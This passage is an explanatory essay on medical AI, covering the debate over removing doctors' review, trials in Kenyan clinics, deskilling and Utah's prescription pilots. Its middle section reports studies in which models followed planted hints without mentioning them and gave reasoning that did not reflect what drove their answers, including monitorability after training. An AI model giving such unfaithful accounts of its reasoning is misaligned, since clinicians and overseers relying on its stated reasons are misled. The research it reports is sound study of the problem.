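They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work, perhaps much of it, by 2030. In an interview reported in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel illustrates the third step with an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. By the earlier calculation about when to overrule an AI, a doctor supervising this AI has almost nothing to correct and can easily do more harm than good.

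Two of the four authors stand to profit if the prediction comes true. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The physician Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. That may be true, but it is a reason to check all such essays more carefully. Readers can check the third step, on which the conclusion depends, against other researchers' experiments.

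### What critics reply

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that many of the studies offered as evidence were simulations, many were not blinded and some don't support the claim, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. The cardiologist Eric Topol calls the claim unproven because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Emanuel accepts that real-world studies are scarce, but says this is because the lack of rules on liability and payment makes them hard to run.

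Whyte also told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Neither remark shows that doctors improve an AI's diagnoses. The first is about what else doctors do, and a patient's answer to the second could reasonably depend on whether the doctor or the model is more likely to recognize a heart attack.

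In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Robert Wachter (2026), a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, concedes that AI will often outperform doctors when given a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But patients often don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which chatbots did much worse when laypeople described a case to them than when they received the written case. In a response included in the post, Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that the participants were passing on somebody else's symptoms, and that a person who really had the worst headache of her life would say so. That is plausible for a headache, but less so for a symptom whose importance the patient doesn't recognize.

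A critique published beneath Prasad's post extends this objection. In experiments with written cases, an expert has already gathered the facts and removed the errors, so a doctor can correct only the AI's reasoning. Real records contain outdated diagnoses and contradictions. This is a serious gap in the evidence, and the experiments may miss much of what doctors contribute. But the gap supports having somebody check the facts before the AI sees them, which is a different job from reviewing the AI's conclusion afterwards.

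Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence from practice is a study of 461 online visits in which an AI chatted with each patient and recommended treatment. The doctors could see the AI's recommendations, but judges still rated the doctors' decisions lower than the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the study covered only simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and that the judges were not blinded. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The study therefore supports using AI alone only in cases where it made a recommendation.

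Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked on Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, argue that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because an AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). Their argument doesn't depend on doctors making the AI's diagnoses more accurate.

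### Other ways to divide the work

The third step of the JAMA argument generalizes from the teams researchers have studied to every team a hospital could create. In the trials described above, the doctor usually saw the AI's answer to every case and could overrule it. Even if that arrangement does worse than AI alone, others might not.

A hospital can always leave every case to the AI, so the most accurate way to divide cases between doctors and the AI is at least as accurate as the AI alone. It is more accurate if the hospital can identify in advance a group of patients whom doctors diagnose better, as in the earlier example of an AI that did badly with a minority. The dispute is about whether hospitals can find such groups.

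Rajpurkar proposes sorting cases by the AI's confidence. The AI would handle the cases where its confidence is high. Doctors would handle the rest and see the AI's answer only when they are unsure. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, the AI has high confidence in its diagnoses for 800 and gets 760 of them right, but gets only 140 of the other 200 right. Alone, it gets 900 right. If doctors diagnose the 200 and get 150 right, the total rises to 910, and they have 800 fewer patients to diagnose. But cases that are hard for an AI may be hard for doctors too. If the doctors get only 120 right, the total falls to 880. A hospital would have to measure how well its doctors do on the cases the AI would pass to them.

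A plausible rule for when to overrule the AI can lead to more wrong diagnoses. One such rule is to overrule it when its sources don't seem to support its answer. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors judged whether the sources supported the answer. In 75 decisions, the doctor saw no support and either the doctor or the AI was right, but not both. The AI was right in 50 of these, so overruling it every time would have produced 25 fewer correct answers than accepting its answer every time.

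A hospital can also combine the two opinions with a formula, so that nobody has to choose between them. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* did this for scans of unborn babies' brains, giving equal weight to an AI's probability and a senior doctor's confidence. The combination was right in 98.1% of cases, compared with 97% for the AI and 96.8% for the doctors. The test set had only 100 cases, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence that combining helps. The doctors were also nearly as accurate as the AI, so the result doesn't contradict the JAMA essay, which is about tasks where AI is consistently better.

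Chess, which the essay's supporters offer as a precedent, counts against the third step. According to Medical Economics, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and no unaided person has beaten an unaided computer since 2005, but computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers only by 2017. If the teams kept their lead until shortly before then, they were the strongest players for about a decade after people alone had stopped winning. The same history supports Emanuel and his colleagues' longer-term prediction, because the teams eventually lost their advantage.

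## Whether stated reasons are true and useful

Doctors using an AI would make fewer mistakes if they could tell when to trust it, and reading its reasons might help them do that. Researchers have tested whether these reasons are faithful, meaning they match what led to the answer, and whether reading them improves people's decisions. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. A doctor may learn a lot from sound reasons that played no part in producing the AI's answer, and a faithful account of a mistake may still mislead her.

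### What people know about their own reasons

People's accounts of their own judgements are less reliable than they feel. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which passers-by examined four identical pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

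Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their judgements from common beliefs about what would be a sensible cause, rather than observing the causes directly. In several experiments, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation guessed the same causes that participants reported. People can still be right about their reasons, because the sensible cause is often the real one. In the stocking experiment, the last pair's position may also have made it seem better made. If so, "it seemed better made" was a true but incomplete explanation.

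Researchers test doctors' stated reasons by giving each doctor descriptions of many invented patients. They calculate which facts predict the doctor's decisions and compare these with the facts the doctor claims to use. In the 1990s, Jonathan Evans, Clare Harries and colleagues did this with British general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. The doctors tended to claim they used more facts than their decisions reflected.

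Suppose a doctor says she considers cholesterol, smoking, weight and family history, but only cholesterol and smoking change what she prescribes. If she tells a patient that his family history counted, her explanation is sincere and medically sensible but partly false. However, inferring from prescriptions which facts matter to a doctor can miss those with only a small influence, so this method may make doctors look somewhat less self-aware than they are.

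### Whether an AI mentions a planted hint

Researchers can test whether an AI's stated reasons are true by adding something to a question that shouldn't affect the answer, then checking whether the reasons mention it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three widely used models 100 medical exam questions, then repeated the questions with a hint stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

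| Model | Right without a hint | Chose the wrong option the hint named | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

A doctor reading ChatGPT's or Gemini's medical argument for a wrong answer usually could not have known that the hint had led to that answer. Claude mentioned the hint much more often than the other two did, but followed it about as often. Newer models have since replaced all three.

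The hint in this experiment was crude, and a student whose examiner told him the answer might reasonably believe it too. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used hints closer to those in a clinic, such as a sentence claiming that most of the user's colleagues favoured a certain answer. It tested whether small models would stop mentioning such hints after being trained to write shorter reasoning. Mentioning a hint takes only one sentence, and the models mostly kept doing so at a similar rate, except when the training had shortened their reasoning very heavily.

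But a planted hint is easier to report than a bias the model learned in training. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models trained to reason before answering mentioned planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. The 2026 paper's own results suggest that reasoning models may be no better than others at disclosing biases learned in training. If so, a model's explanation could include a colleague's suggestion but omit that the patient's race influenced the answer.

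*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model's reasoning can omit a hint and still pass other tests of faithfulness. The objection is fair, because leaving out one influence makes an account incomplete rather than false. But when a patient is misdiagnosed, the omitted influence may be the one that caused the error.

### Whether the cited facts affect the answer

Researchers can also delete a fact that the AI cited and see whether its answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this with six models and 150 medical exam questions, and the answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts. Afolabi and colleagues deleted the steps of a model's reasoning from the question one at a time, and about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

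The other reasons may still be true despite these low figures. Suppose a careful doctor diagnoses pneumonia from a patient's fever, cough and a cloudy patch on the chest X-ray. The cough was one of her reasons, even though she would have made the same diagnosis without knowing about it. Deleting one fact changes the answer only if the rest of the evidence is finely balanced.

This could also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed wrong answers more often than right ones (40% versus 21%), which they call a paradox. Models tend to go wrong on questions where they weight the evidence for competing answers about equally, so a small edit can change the answer. Some of the changes were probably also random, since deletions changed answers more often in cases where the model was less consistent when given the full question repeatedly. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable*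 (2026) warns against judging faithfulness from a single run.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinically important words in exam questions, then checked the models' answers and whether their written reasoning mentioned the new word. For example, when they changed a question to ask which drug prevents *chronic* mountain sickness, one model still reasoned about the acute form. Across the 11 small models whose reasoning the researchers could read, an average of 72.9% of such changes showed up in neither the reasoning nor the answer.

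Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of the edited questions they checked, so keeping it was usually not a mistake. A doctor wouldn't mention every altered detail either. Two other tests in the same study provide better evidence. The models were about as accurate after the researchers corrupted their reasoning, and no less accurate when asked to answer without reasoning. The written steps therefore seem to have contributed little to the answers, at least in these models.

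A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the stated reasons led to the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reasons can be correct and complete without having caused the answer, so a test of faithfulness has to change something and observe the result. A doctor could do a rough version by deleting a fact from her question to a chatbot and asking again in a new conversation. She can't do this with a colleague, who would remember the fact.

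### Whether the reasons predict the next answer

If an explanation is faithful, it should help people predict the AI's answers about similar patients. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A model might diagnose heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. A faithful explanation of the first answer should mention age.

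The researchers asked other models to predict the second answer, with and without the explanation of the first. Their score is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 86%, the score is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 20 percentage points possible. On questions about health, business and ethics, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations were informative but far from complete.

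Some explanations were worse than none, with 5% to 15%, depending on the model, leading every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson had found no such advantage in people, whose accounts of their own reasons matched outsiders' guesses. The experiments are too different to show that models have better access to their own reasons than people do. But the finding about models is evidence against the view that an AI's explanation is just a plausible story that any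 other system could have written.

A model's explanations can also become less faithful after further training. One of the models in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study predicted whether patients had diabetes and gave blood glucose as the deciding factor. At first this explanation was accurate, since the model predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After training to shorten its reasoning, it still gave raised glucose as the main risk factor, but it also predicted diabetes for about a quarter of patients with normal glucose. A hospital that has tested a model's explanations would therefore have to test them again after each update.

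### The double-standard argument

As Hatherley and colleagues argued, rejecting an AI's explanations for being unfaithful looks like a double standard when medicine accepts doctors' flawed ones.

The argument assumes that AI's explanations are about as faithful as doctors', which nobody has established. Researchers asked doctors which facts they weigh across many patients, while most tests of AI examine the explanation of a single answer. A fair comparison would give doctors and models the same cases with the same planted hints. Even if doctors did no better, patients could trust doctors' explanations less instead of trusting AI's more.

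A common reply is that a doctor's explanation is more than a report on her own thinking, because patients can question her, hold her to what she said and blame her if it was dishonest. Patients can question a chatbot too, but its reasons may be less stable. When Bolla and colleagues asked models the same question ten times, the lists of key factors overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average. The reasoning as a whole stayed much more similar, so differences in wording may explain part of the low overlap. Questioning often fails with people too. The passers-by who chose the stockings on the right still denied that position had affected their choice when asked about it.

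Holding a doctor to her reasons is more valuable. If she says she is treating pneumonia because of a cloudy patch on the X-ray, and a radiologist recognizes the patch as an old scar, she has to give up the diagnosis or find other grounds for it. Her stated reason then guides what she does next, even if it wasn't what first made her think of pneumonia. But an AI can also meet this standard, and Mayne and colleagues' method measures something close to it. Researchers can check a model's consistency on thousands of pairs of patients, which they could never do with one doctor.

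Doctors can be blamed, which gives them a motive to be honest that a model doesn't have. But blame deters lies better than sincere mistakes, because a doctor who wrongly believes that family history influenced her judgment doesn't know that her explanation is false. Blame also requires only that somebody answer for the reasons given to the patient, and a doctor can answer for reasons an AI wrote if she has checked them.

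These replies don't assume that doctors are more accurate than AI, so improvements in AI's accuracy don't weaken them. They support having a person vouch for the reasons a patient hears, but not requiring that person to reach the diagnosis independently.

### Laypeople and doctors judging skin disease

Reasons may still help the people who receive them, whether or not the reasons are faithful. *Nature Medicine* published a study of this question in August 2026. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports the same main figures from the published version.

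In the first experiment, 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Some people saw only its answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to their accuracy.

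| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Answer and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Answer and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Answer and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the answer alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for other systems, and *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, written explanations would improve accuracy when

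4.8*a* > 6.5(1 − *a*), or *a* > 0.58

The same kind of explanation could therefore help users of an AI that is right 80% of the time and harm users of one that is right half the time. This calculation gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm. The overall differences between the four kinds of help were also small enough to be due to chance.

These people averaged 75.8% accuracy with the AI's help, while the AI's own answers were right 83.3% of the time. They would have done better by accepting all its answers, so following it too much was not their main problem. But the explanations did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, laypeople even found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

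In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors did a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, though the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly lowered their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to medical expertise.

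That conclusion is too strong, because doctors who are right about one time in nine have few correct answers to abandon. The doctors also rejected or downgraded much good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but with its help the doctors ranked the correct disease first only about 33% of the time and in their top three about 60% of the time.

Written explanations did help the doctors judge when they were right. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49. A doctor who can better judge when she is right can order more tests for the patients who need them, even if she doesn't diagnose more diseases correctly.

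In both experiments, wrong AI answers did more harm to people who saw them before making their own judgement. This supports asking doctors to answer first, although Everett and colleagues' trial found no measurable benefit from that order.

### Specialists who did better with reasons

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasons scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

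Part of this gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it had to reason step by step and 75% when it just gave a diagnosis. In cases where its answer and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasons had no significant benefit. They did show a benefit across all cases after statistical adjustment for correctness, so they may have helped somewhat.

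Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their view that the reasons helped radiologists recognize the AI's errors. Radiologists accepted about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasons, and between 25% and 31% when they saw little or no explanation. They also accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was flawed (94%) as when it was sound (91%). If they had been checking the reasoning carefully, the flaws should have made them more doubtful. Reasons had made wrong answers harder for laypeople to reject, but they did not have that effect on these specialists.

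Another group saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. Hatherley and colleagues had suggested showing doctors several answers to keep them from settling on one too quickly, but a list may instead seem to cover every possibility. The comparison between formats is rough because GPT-4 made only a handful of mistakes in each, and not on the same cases.

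*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, found a smaller benefit. Dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their sensitivity and specificity) was 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI explained its answers than when it didn't.

### Why a true reason can support a wrong answer

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that written reasoning encourages people to defer to AI. Because the steps resemble a person's thinking, readers start to believe the system can reason. If they also believe AI is superior to people, they have a motive to let it decide. The paper has no experiment of its own, but it cites a study in which clinicians saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts, and some supposed the model must know something they didn't.

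The paper recommends discouraging people from asking a model to give reasons for its answers. This goes too far, since a doctor can check a stated fact, such as low sodium, regardless of how the AI reached its answer. But readers may not check. The paper cites research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked on a source.

The paper is right that even a faithful explanation may not expose an error. In the earlier sepsis example, the triage system could have accurately reported that it rated the woman as low risk because her heart rate was reassuring. A doctor who didn't know that beta-blockers were slowing her heart might have found this more reassuring than the rating alone.

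Checking a reason therefore involves finding out both whether it is true and how strongly it supports the diagnosis. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the written explanation included the fact that the mole's two halves didn't match. Suppose 60% of melanomas are asymmetrical, but so are 30% of the harmless moles that people worry about. Asymmetry then only doubles the odds of melanoma, raising a 10% chance to 18%.

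A layperson who sees that the mole is asymmetrical can become surer of the wrong answer, because the explanation didn't mention the 30%. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the result for doctors, who may have to talk a patient out of a wrong diagnosis as well as find the right one. A doctor who knows how common asymmetry is in harmless moles can explain why the AI's reason is weak. An AI could explain this too, if its developers required it to report how often each sign occurs in people without the disease.

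## What has happened in clinics

Most of the experiments described so far used written cases, past scans or actors. Studies in working clinics can also show whether patients recover, and whether the people who check an AI stay skilled enough to check it. The largest took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

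### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs the language model GPT-4o in the background while an officer fills in the patient's record. When the officer finishes a section, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing but can then ignore it. Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

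*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors checked the notes for mistakes. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies that the diagnostic error rate fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%.

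But the doctors were judging notes, so if an officer asked about a symptom and didn't write down the answer, they would see a gap in the history. A tool that reminds people to write more can therefore reduce the errors they find without improving care as much. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

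### A trial that followed the patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial published in 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the tool helped patients. They randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool reviewed each reported problem.

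| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or admission to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Feverish patients for whom antibiotics were correctly given or withheld | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In a review of 2,000 records, however, officers with the AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnoses, treatment plans and the completeness of their notes. They could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so part of the improvement may come from the AI's writing rather than a change in what the officers did for patients.

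The failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. For example, treatment might fail for 1% of patients without AI and 0.8% with it at one clinic, and for 4% and 3.2% at another. If half of the AI group but only a quarter of the other group attend the second clinic, the overall failure rates are 2.0% with AI and 1.75% without, even though AI prevents a fifth of the failures at each clinic. In Kenya, the groups were spread unevenly. One clinic contributed 329 patients with AI and 24 without, and another contributed 90 with AI and 585 without.

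The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish that AI helped. The data are still more compatible with a useful benefit than with a substantial harm.

### What a rare outcome can detect

Most primary care patients have an illness that will pass or that standard treatment will cure, so many wrong diagnoses have no visible effect within two weeks. If the tool prevents 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits, as the first study implies, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, it prevents about 3 failures per 1,000 visits, which would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.7%.

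The usual formula for the number of patients a trial needs in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, is

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between failure rates of 2.0% and 1.7% would take about 31,600 patients in each group. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their estimate by 1.5 because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The same adjustment here gives a total of about 95,000 patients, ten times as many as the trial had. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have required the tool to prevent half of all failures. Better notes and fewer diagnostic errors are therefore compatible with an unchanged failure rate. Deaths and hospital admissions are even rarer, and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world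 primary care trial* reports that detecting a modest effect on them could take more than 100,000 patients.

The physician Sumant Ranji draws a broader lesson from the trial in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, his reply to the JAMA essay that favoured autonomous AI. He says that decades of work on the quality of care have taught the medical profession to separate processes, such as following a guideline, from outcomes, such as recovery. Hospitals have adopted some process measures with little evidence that these help patients. Ranji warns that studies of AI may repeat this mistake, since most measure steps such as choosing tests or naming the disease.

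The warning is right, especially for scores given to written notes. But Ranji says that in Kenya the process improved and the outcome did not, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest improvement in outcomes. If, by his standard, AI must improve patients' outcomes before it replaces a doctor's review, hospitals should also ask whether the review improves outcomes. The Kenyan trial can't answer that because it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

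The trial does show how officers used the advice. A panel of doctors examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 of them. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's choice justified in only 284. Officers may have had reasons that the record didn't show, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Still, much good advice apparently never affected the patient's care, which is another reason the failure rate may not have changed.

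### Disagreements in online urgent care

The study of online visits that the JAMA essay's supporters cite also judged recommendations instead of outcomes. Published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, it tested a system from the company K Health that questions patients for about five minutes and reads their records before the doctor sees them. According to Sensible Medicine, the researchers started with 1,023 visits and kept 733 with common complaints. They then removed 94 with incomplete records, 133 in which the AI made no recommendation because its confidence was too low, and 45 in which the clinician wasn't a doctor, leaving 461.

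The AI and the doctor agreed completely in 262 of these visits and differed in some way in the other 199. In 88 of the disagreements, the judges found both recommendations at least reasonable. In the remaining 111, at least one was inadequate or potentially harmful. The doctor's recommendation was worse in 71 of these (64%) and the AI's in 40 (36%).

If the judges were right, doctors who always adopted the AI's recommendation would have made 40 inferior decisions instead of 71. A doctor who could recognize those 40 would have done better still, but the study doesn't show that anyone could. In 114 of the 199 cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed, the judges' ratings were at least two grades apart on a four-grade scale, so one judge might call a decision optimal and another inadequate. The judges were also not blinded, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health.

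One reader of Sensible Medicine's article objected that any doctor would look excellent if she could leave out the fifth of cases she was least sure about. This is a fair objection to comparing the AI with doctors in general, but it matters less if a hospital divides the work as Rajpurkar proposes, with the AI passing its uncertain cases to doctors. Those doctors might then see far fewer easy cases to practise on, however.

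### Skill loss and skill gain

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

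A fall of 6 percentage points is large, but the study can't show that AI caused it. It compared different patients before and after AI was introduced, and it included no centres without AI. Busier schedules or a change in which patients came for examination could also have caused the fall. Three months is also too short to tell whether the fall would continue, level off or reverse.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, patients might still be better off. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 5 more patients per 100 when the AI is running and, because they have lost skill, in 6 fewer per 100 when it is off. If a hospital uses the AI in 9,500 of its 10,000 examinations, its doctors find adenomas in 475 more patients with it and 30 fewer without it. This assumes that the doctor's skill matters only when the AI is off, but the doctor steers the camera, and the AI can mark only what the camera shows.

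The finding is more worrying for the idea that doctors can stay in practice by doing some of their work without AI. After the centres introduced AI, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it, so they still did many examinations without it. If AI did cause the fall, mixing aided and unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

Other experiments have found that AI can help people learn. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, asked medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first of two experiments, some saw an AI's assessment during training, some while diagnosing the test cases, some at both stages and some at neither.

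| When novices saw the AI's assessment | Accuracy on test cases |
|---|---|
| Never | 68% |
| During training only | 71% |
| During the test cases only | 75% |
| During both | 81% |

The second row is the evidence of learning, because those novices worked on the test cases without the AI. Their gain was small and came from fewer false alarms. They also seemed to miss slightly more cancers than the novices who had never seen the AI, though the difference was only marginally significant.

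The second experiment found a larger benefit. Novices who had the AI for their first 15 cases but not for the next 15 were 10 percentage points more accurate on the later cases than novices who had never had it, and they caught more of the cancers. Another group saw only the AI's probabilities during training, without the features that explained them, and was still about 5 points more accurate without help afterwards. This suggests that answers that are usually right can help novices learn to recognize cancer on a scan, even without reasons, which weakens the argument that doctors can learn only from a transparent system.

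The Polish and Chinese results are compatible. Novices have much to learn, and the AI gave them a mostly correct answer for each scan, as a teacher would. Experienced doctors have less to gain from the answers and more to lose if they stop searching carefully. The novices also had to study each scan and decide for themselves, whereas a box on a colonoscopy screen shows doctors where to look. The study by He and colleagues tested people within one set of 30 cases, so it measured learning but not whether skill lasts through months of routine use.

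He and colleagues also examined whether the novices made the same mistakes as each other, which determines how useful a second opinion is. They simulated committees in which a third person settled disagreements between the first two. Committees of novices who had used the AI in their early cases were almost as accurate as they would have been if their members' errors were independent. Using AI only in training raised individual accuracy but did not make the members' errors more independent. For checking an AI, however, it matters more whether people repeat the AI's errors. In the first experiment, novices who saw the AI's assessment while diagnosing went along with it in about a third of the cases it got wrong, whether or not they had also trained with it.

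Penda's clinics provide weaker evidence of learning. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the officer's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Officers may have been improving their own practice, as Korom and colleagues conclude, or they may have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Testing them without the tool would have distinguished between these explanations.

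### Withdrawing doctors' review in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can prescribe with less and less review by doctors. A state programme lets companies try products that existing rules would block. Under this programme, Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer questions and pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In October, Nolla Health went further with an AI that assesses acne from a face scan and selects a new treatment from eight creams and gels, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports.

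| Doctors' review | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| All prescriptions, afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 400 patients |
| A sample, afterwards | From then on | From then on, at least 10% a month |

A company must meet set requirements to advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that Nolla-type pilots need at least 95% agreement between the AI and doctors, and no cases where the AI ignored a rule that should have stopped it. For Legion Health, whose pilot covers renewals of mental health medicines, the office requires more than 98% agreement in the first stage and more than 99% in the second.

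Doctronic's first results cover five months in which doctors still had to approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of those referrals were too cautious.

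The 97% is generous because a second doctor looked only at the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. But 91% may be about as high as agreement can get. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, a threshold of 98% or 99% tests whether a company has chosen like-minded reviewers as much as whether its AI is safe.

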